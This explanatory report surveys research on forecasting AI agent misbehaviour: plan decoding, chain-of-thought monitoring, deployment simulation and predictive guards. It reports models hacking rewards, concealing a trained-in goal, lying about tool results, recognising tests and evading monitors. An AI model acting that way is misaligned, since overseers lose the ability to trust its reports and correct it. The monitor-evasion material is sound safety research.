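A group of agents can behave very differently from its members. Suppose one agent in 1,000 starts doing something forbidden of its own accord. A tester who runs 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 1,000 agents at work, at least one will probably start. How far the behaviour then spreads depends on how many others each participant draws in. If the average is 0.5, each starter leads to a group of about two, and if it is 0.9, a group of about ten. If the average is above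 1, the behaviour can spread through much of the population.

Tests of single agents measure how often an agent starts a behaviour, but not how readily others join in. That readiness may also change suddenly, for instance when someone gives all the agents access to a shared file. Forecasting how a group will behave therefore requires testing groups whose agents communicate under the same conditions as in real use.

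### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether short runs predict long ones by changing only the length of the run. They could build a simulated office in which an agent handles a stream of similar bookings, so that a longer run contains more work but no harder work. They would run current models for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With 300 runs at each length, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a given behaviour at least once if it occurs in 1% of runs. They would record overspending and ignored instructions as well as success, and repeat the experiment with groups of agents that can communicate.

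Before starting the longer runs, the researchers would use the shorter ones to publish forecasts of how often each behaviour will occur and in which runs. If the forecast rates proved accurate for several new models, developers would have good reason to rely on short tests for similar work. If the rates proved inaccurate beyond, say, 1,000 steps, developers would know not to rely on short tests to predict behaviour past that point.

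The experiment could also show how well anyone could predict the outcome of a single run. Halfway through each run, the researchers would save the agent's record and the state of the simulated office, then continue the run from that point 30 times. Suppose half of all runs end over budget, so the outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If half of the saved runs go over budget in 90% of their continuations, and the other half in 10%, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The situation at the halfway point would then account for 64% of the variance, and a good enough forecaster could predict most of the overspending. But if every saved run went over budget in about half of its continuations, no forecast made at that point could do better than chance.

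## Can a model's plans be read before it acts?

Halfway through a task, an agent's situation may already have determined how the task will end, but a forecaster can use this only if they can observe the relevant information. The record of past actions often won't be enough, because an agent that is about to pay for a hotel may only have compared prices so far. Its activations, or the reasoning it writes before each action, might reveal more. Researchers have looked in both for signs of what a model will do next, though the work on activations is mostly on small models writing short texts.

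### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov's plan to predict chains of themes could work only if activations contain information about later text. In its first attempts, his camp team used predictors to estimate the activations over the next 20 tokens of a text from those over the first 100. The results were disappointing because the predictors gave much the same output whatever text they started from.

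In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had more success predicting a model's next paragraph. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, write up to a million texts. The break between two paragraphs is a token, and the model computes that token's activations before it writes any of the new paragraph. The team saved these activations and decoded them in two ways.

In one method, researchers give a fresh copy of the model a prompt that contains only a paragraph break. They replace the copy's activations at the break with activations saved from the original text, then let it write up to 128 tokens. The copy has never seen that text, so anything it writes about the same subject must come from the saved activations.

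The other method uses SONAR, a program that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text. The team trained a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR numbers from the saved activations. SONAR then turned each prediction into text.

An embedding model converted each decoded text into a list of numbers, a, and the paragraph Llama had actually written into another list, b. The decoded text's score is its similarity to that paragraph, measured as the cosine of the angle between the lists, a·b / (|a||b|). The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common.

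| How the text was produced | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Model continues a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Copy continues from the saved activations | 0.43 |
| Model sees the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Trained map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Model rewrites the paragraph with all the earlier text | 0.82 |

Decoding the activations was therefore about as informative as seeing the paragraph's first five tokens. The trained map was better at finding the subject, with 76% of its texts at least in a related field, compared with 43% for the copy. The copy recovered specific details more often than the map did, but only in 15% of cases.

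The 0.82 may be the most important figure for a forecaster, because anyone who can run the model can let it write the paragraph, which gives a much better prediction than either decoder. Decoding would be more useful where running the model ahead is difficult, for instance when an agent's next steps depend on a hotel's reply. Pochinkov and colleagues didn't test decoding on agents.

They also tried to predict an outline of the whole text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the real outline's subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but only 24% shared even basic details with it. The match in subject is weak evidence of planning, because the prompts already gave a title and a list of topics, so the activations may just have contained what the model had read.

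Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on set topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, to find out when information about a new paragraph appears. Texts decoded just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for those decoded at the break. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and mostly represents the paragraph it is about to write, but acknowledge that their methods could miss a plan spread over many tokens.

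Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion. Both are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how far ahead the most capable models plan.

### When information becomes a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if someone can decode information about its output at that scale in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is too broad. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe (a small predictor trained on activations) could probably predict the next few numbers, even though the model needs no plan to write them. Under their stricter definition, an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to write a particular word or idea later and to write something that leads up to it.

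Researchers can test what causes a model's output by changing its activations and seeing what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

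When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. These changes worked only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the middle of the line, as the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like" and set up a comparison.

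This is strong evidence of planning, partly because the team had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also took a person several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is too slow to follow an agent through a week of work.

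Other models can contain the same information without using it in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well on the largest models in three families (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B). They then replaced the activations at the break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, it had almost no effect, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line instead.

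A probe can give good forecasts in familiar conditions without finding a plan. Suppose the charity's booking agent has just read that a hotel costs £3,200. Its activations will probably encode that this is over budget, and a probe could learn that overspending often follows. But if the developer then retrains the agent to ask the manager first, the activations will still encode the high price, and the probe may keep predicting overspending. Deleting the information that the probe reads also won't stop the agent from paying, unless the agent uses that information to decide. Anyone who wants to change what the agent does, or to predict it in new conditions, therefore needs to know what causes its choices.

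### Do larger models plan further ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing features for words like "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", so the models used these features to pick the article.

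This plan extends only one word ahead. When the same models completed couplets, they began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features often changed the final word, but the words before it did not clearly lead up to the new rhyme.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found more planning in tests of 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between lines with each rhyme, then added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. In one example, this changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

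They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. The model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that it had generated the rest of the line to fit that rhyme. Maar and colleagues found this in every model they tested. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

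Maar and colleagues' disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is partly about methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they tested whether the line's wording led up to it, which could have hidden a weak effect. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line before their test. They agree with Ma and Rui about where the plan is stored: in most models, changing the last word of the first line works much better than changing the line break.

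Signs of planning grew with model size in all three studies, but size was not the only factor. Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. The studies also do not show plans growing from a few words to hundreds of actions. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency.

Agents may plan more than these experiments suggest. In ordinary training, a language model is always given the correct earlier words, even if its own choice would have led to a dead end. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because their bad choices have consequences. Many agents have been trained this way.

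### Outcomes that no activation encodes

A decoder can't find a destination that the system doesn't represent, as with the robot that walks north. The school's storage agent is a more realistic case. When it deletes the old pupil records on Monday, the bursar hasn't yet asked for a smaller backup bill, so the agent has no plan to shorten the backup period and no method of reading its activations could find one. On Thursday its activations may well encode "thirty days", but it may never have worked out how this affects the records it deleted on Monday.

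A decoder trained on the outcomes of earlier runs might still give a warning, because it could learn that a shorter backup period after large deletions often leads to lost data. Pochinkov and colleagues see this kind of inference as a possible flaw in their research, since a complex enough decoder could infer plans that the model doesn't have, but it would be useful in a forecasting tool. The decoder would need past cases to learn from, however, and there are few of these for irreversible harm.

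Decoding is more promising for goals that the model does represent but won't disclose. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to exploit biases in the models that scored its answers. This version was reluctant to admit the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. They had put the goal there themselves, however, and a goal that nobody had thought of would be harder to recognise.

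### Reasoning that the model writes down

Reading what a model writes is much easier than decoding its activations. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that developers should monitor this text and try to keep it informative. They give two reasons why it might reveal a model's intentions.

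One reason a model's plans may be readable is that models need to write to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones but not back. To feed a result from its last layer into its first, a model has to write the result down as a token and read it on the next pass. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text. The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to.

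Before a model misbehaves, it often writes down what it is about to do. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The booking agent might write that the hotel is over budget, that the card will cover it and that it will tell the manager afterwards. This would show a monitor both planned steps, paying and telling the manager, before the agent took either. A written plan can cover many more steps than a decoded paragraph, although the agent may change the plan when the hotel replies.

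The text can also mislead. When researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer. Someone who read those steps could still predict the answer, but would be wrong about how the model reached it, and so about what the model would do without the hint.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that the opportunity may not last. Longer reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less like readable English. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the text reflect its decisions less faithfully, and new designs could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning.

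*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track legibility (whether a reader can follow the chain of thought) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the result). Another language model can score both with little compute. Developers could use these scores to notice that the chain of thought is becoming less informative before a monitor misses something serious.

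### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Another passage, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to.

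OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. This improvement doesn't cancel out the loss of monitorability. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals 9 of those cases. If its successor misbehaves in only 5 but its reasoning reveals 3 of them, the number of hidden cases rises from one to two.

Astra can also do a lot without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, with no chain of thought, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the tests were nearly too easy for it. The same researchers had predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimate is right, the argument that models must write down their reasoning still applies to a week-long project,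 but we can't rely on it for smaller decisions within the project, such as paying for a hotel without asking, which needs far less than half an hour of thought.

Design changes could widen this gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing a token, allowing more successive steps without any text. The safety experts quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Both men had put their names to Korbak and colleagues' warning about new designs the year before.

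### How to measure the warning each source gives

The simulated office could show where early warnings come from, as well as test whether short runs predict long ones. With the same figures as before, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of ending over budget has an average squared error of 0.25. One who knows the true chance for every saved run has an error of 0.09, so the best possible improvement is 0.16.

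The researchers would then give forecasters different information about the same runs. A forecaster who saw only actions and results might have an error of 0.21. Adding the chain of thought might reduce it to 0.13, and then adding the activations might reduce it to 0.12. The chain of thought would provide half of the possible improvement, and the activations would add almost nothing. Repeating the comparison 10, 100 and 1,000 steps before the booking would show how early each source becomes useful. Running it on models of several sizes would show whether more capable agents give more or less warning.

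The researchers could test whether the agent uses the plan the forecasters read by editing that plan and continuing the run. They might change "ask the manager first" to "book now" in the written plan, or make the equivalent change in the activations. If the agent still asked the manager, the plan would not be guiding it, and forecasts based on that plan could fail when conditions changed.

They would also have to test the agent without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to know which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought before they can base a safety case on reading its reasoning. If the booking agent overspends just as often without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought that never mentions overspending should not reassure the manager.

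## Can misbehaviour be forecast before release?

Developers must decide whether to release a model before they have seen it work for real users, so any forecast has to come from tests. These tests are useful only if they resemble real use and can reveal harm that occurs once in many thousands of runs. OpenAI has made progress on making tests realistic by running new models on old conversations. Revealing such rare harm is much harder, especially if it has never happened before.

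### Replaying past conversations

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that people wrote for the purpose, or picked because earlier models handled them badly. Such prompts can reveal what a model might do wrong, but not how often it will, because few users write anything like them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, which has five steps:

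1. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model, checks every reply for each known kind. If it finds a false claim about a web search in 40 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
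5. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The study covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some involve forbidden content, such as harassment, and others involve conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

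Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, and only some of those were made before its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved its method after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### Forecasts against real rates

The simplest useful forecast for a release decision is whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The difference is large, but the sample is small, and nine of the 13 cases came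 from the models that the team studied in hindsight.

The forecast rates were often close to the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. One clear success was the forecast for lying about tools, where a model misreports or invents a tool's results. GPT-5.2 had done this 65 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and the real rate was 207.

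A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Over all 20 categories, deployment simulation was not measurably more accurate than this guess (p = 0.66). Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It therefore helps most where the rate changes this much, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

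The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, also too low but much closer. If this behaviour had been dangerous, the forecast would have given OpenAI false confidence.

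To find out what went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the large errors did come from the simulation, which ran the model through different software from the real service. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the software, but measuring how much that helped will require another blind forecast.

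Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That accuracy is good enough for a rough outside check on a chat model, but old chats are unlikely to help much in forecasting how agents will behave.

### Do models recognise the test?

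Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) by giving GPT-5.2, in a fresh session, records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

The clues that a conversation was a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

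A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not think about being tested while working. In tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer), GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Such thoughts also appeared to influence the model's decisions more often in the traditional alignment tests.

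These results are encouraging for ordinary conversations, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. In a real forecast, the new model would continue an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do serious damage. If a developer adds such a chance, the situation may look like a test again, which is the dilemma behind Cohen's proposed ban.

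### From one reply to a long run

The main study forecasts and grades only a single reply, without simulating what the user does next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the estimates. But a grader checking single replies for misconduct would find nothing wrong when the school's storage agent shortens the backup period.

Williams and colleagues also tried the method on coding agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with GPT-5.4. They cut off each record after the user's last message and had GPT-5.5 continue from there. A typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. They therefore used another model to simulate the tools, which made up a plausible result whenever the agent issued a command.

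The simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model tested how realistic the results were by reading the start of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and picking which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

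A realistic continuation can still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose an agent misbehaves only after a certain tool failure, which happens in one real run in 1,000, and the simulator never produces that failure. Even the best possible judge would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.95% of the time, because the other 999 real runs look just like simulated ones. Yet the forecast rate of misbehaviour would be zero. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment, so this could easily happen in practice.

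The simulator also has less information to work from when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is more likely in a longer run. Runs in which GPT-5.4 repeated its own work provide better evidence than the judge's choices, because the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but the paper does not compare these forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. A convincing test of long-run forecasts would compare them with the model's behaviour at the end of whole projects, after users had reacted to the agent's work and given it new instructions.

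### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare event. Suppose a developer checks n independent runs and finds no case of some harmful behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n runs with no misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below 3/n. If the charity's agent stays within budget in 300 test bookings, it probably overspends in less than 1% of bookings of that kind.

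A test of 200,000 replies that finds no misbehaviour shows only that the rate is below about one in 67,000, which can still be uncomfortably high for a popular product. With ten million messages a day, there could be up to about 150 cases daily. Large samples are also harder to collect when each run is long. A thousand week-long runs add up to about 19 years of running time.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real ones and that the grader never misses a case. If the grader detects only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

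OpenAI acknowledges that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of must be more common than that to be found reliably. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would always notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On these assumptions, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten.

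They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing even once is about 10%.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model may show no failures in a test even though it would comply with one of the dangerous requests once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such requests to forecast failures in much larger deployments. For each query, it measures the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The highest probability among the queries tends to rise as users send more of them, and the forecast depends on how fast it rises.

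They borrow their method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. It describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher when p is higher. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches. They assume that, for the highest scores,

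log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

This is the equation of a straight line, with a (negative) and b found by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Solving for the score gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. The developer then sets n to the number of queries expected after release and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−3. A tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst query in the test.

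Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time, although the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

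These tests mostly measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than finding the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with a broader measure, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest p were off by only five percentage points on average. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently as an agent than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

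### When the worst cases are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this forecast depends on two assumptions. The line has to stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. They applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tried.

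In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually good at extracting it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the test set therefore usually described only the weaker attacks. No statistical method can predict a model's responses to rare prompts if its responses to common prompts contain too little information about them.

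Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst failures are close to the forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Training a model to do well on a risk score may also make that score a worse measure of real risk.

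The wording of a request can also make a test misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could change p by several powers of ten. To measure such small probabilities efficiently, they sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives harmful answers 30% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, then p is 0.003%. In tests on small open-weight models, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than using the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on single questions, not on agents.

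### Forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened

Clean test runs alone can't justify a forecast that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose customers will run an agent N times, and the developer wants the chance of a catastrophe over all those runs to be below 1%. The chance of a catastrophe per run must then be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300N clean test runs to show this, or 300 times as many as customers will make.

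The developer therefore needs evidence about more common events that lead up to the catastrophe. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to extremely long or repetitive replies, a harmless kind of failure. They find, for example, the prompts that produce the worst tenth of replies, then look among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000 without requiring a huge sample at any stage. Their prompts are artificial, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often models fail in real use.

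The probability of a catastrophe could be broken down in a similar way. Suppose an agent attempts something disastrous in one run in 1,000, the monitor misses one attempt in 100, and people fail to reverse the damage from one missed attempt in 100. Multiplying these gives one catastrophe in ten million runs. But each probability has to hold for the cases that got through the previous stage. If the agent makes an attempt only when it notices the monitor is down, the monitor will miss every attempt, and the true rate will be one catastrophe in 100,000 runs.

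A record of accurate forecasts would also count as evidence. A developer could publish forecasts for behaviours 10, 100 and 1,000 times rarer than any it had seen in tests, then check them against real use. Jones and colleagues have extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they checked their forecasts against larger sets of generated queries, not a real deployment. If such forecasts proved accurate for several new models, people would have reason to trust the next forecast for the same kind of behaviour, but less reason to trust one for a new kind of harm or for a model with abilities the earlier models lacked.

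Forecasting an unprecedented event also requires some understanding of its causes. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) cites findings that weather models trained on past data do worse than physical models on record-breaking events. The laws of physics still hold in new conditions. The equivalent for an AI model would be an explanation of why it avoids a disastrous act that could also be used to predict when it would stop doing so. Research on how models plan is still far from this, and can so far explain only some word choices in small and medium-sized models.

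The probability that the agent will attempt the act is the hardest to measure, because a capable agent may recognise a staged opportunity. Without good evidence, a cautious developer should assume that it will try and look only at what would stop it. Testers can measure how well the safeguards work by instructing agents to get past them, as OpenAI did before it resumed training, provided that the agents really try. In the example, the monitor and the ability to reverse damage would together reduce the risk to one in 10,000 per run. If the damage were irreversible, only the monitor would remain, and the risk would be one in 100, which is too high for any responsible developer to give the agent access.

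## Do forecasts made during a task prevent harm?

Some harmful behaviour will appear only once an agent is at work, however thoroughly its developer tests it. A predictive guard forecasts where the work is heading and tries to block harmful behaviour before the agent carries it out. This prevents harm only if the guard correctly identifies the forecast outcome as harmful and if blocking the action still helps. Guards have prevented harm in simulated tasks, but the results depend heavily on how developers train the guard and what they count as success.

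### A guard that writes down the future first

*JANUS* presents a guard called Vanguard, which reads the user's request and the record of the agent's work, but not the agent's activations. Vanguard first writes a few sentences about what the agent will probably do next and the immediate result. It then rereads the record together with this summary and labels the work safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an unsafe label blocks the action.

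In one example, an agent sets up software that calculates the lighting for a video game and works with version 580 of a graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install version 590 to train a model. The lighting software can't use the new version, though installing a driver looks harmless. A guard that connects the update with the earlier task can predict the breakage and prevent it. OpenAI's trajectory-level monitoring also covers the whole course of the work, but Vanguard writes out a forecast before making a judgment.

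To train Vanguard, the team had language models invent tasks and play both the agent and its tools, so nothing real could break. They cut the simulated runs at key decision points, which gave 75,180 examples. GPT-5.5 labelled each example and summarised what happened after the cut. For every example, Vanguard wrote eight forecasts and made eight judgements from each. Half of a forecast's reward came from its similarity to what had happened, and half from the quality of the judgements based on it. When the team rewarded similarity alone, the average rate of harm doubled and the agent completed 35% of ordinary tasks instead of 68%.

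The team tested Vanguard on four benchmarks, using a measure called attack success rate. The name is slightly misleading, because in some of the tasks nobody attacks the agent and it does harm by planning badly. The average rate was 0.071 with Vanguard, 0.230 with six other defences and 0.397 with no guard. The gain was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans whose harm may come late:

| Guard | Attack success rate on LPS-Bench |
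|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Trained without forecasting | 0.211 |
| Vanguard, judging without its forecast | 0.163 |
| Vanguard | 0.075 |
| Vanguard, given the true future | 0.053 |

The forecasts seem to help, since the rate more than doubles when Vanguard has to judge without one. But Vanguard learned to judge with forecasts, so part of the rise may be due to its lack of practice without them.

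Much of the protection also comes late in a run. The rate on LPS-Bench was 0.498 when Vanguard was given only the first quarter of each run, and 0.279 when it was given half. In training, Vanguard was given at most 6,000 characters of the record, or about a thousand words. With that limit, a guard would probably no longer have had the school agent's Monday deletions in its input when the agent shortened the backup period on Thursday.

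*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive guard for agents that operate a computer. In the paper's example, an agent upgrades Python to get a project running, which breaks other services that need the old version. Before each action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the next state of the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then checks both predictions against written safety rules. If every action the agent proposes looks too risky, SafePred sends the agent the reasons and the agent revises its plan. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. Running a large model before every action takes a lot of computation, and *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guard designed to reduce this.

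### When general-purpose models make the forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without forecasts. In the second, it could ask a predictor about a proposed action but was free to ignore the forecast. In the third, forecasts were binding, and a gate checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for the agent to revise. The study tested four models, each as both agent and predictor, on simulated household chores and digital office work with access rules.

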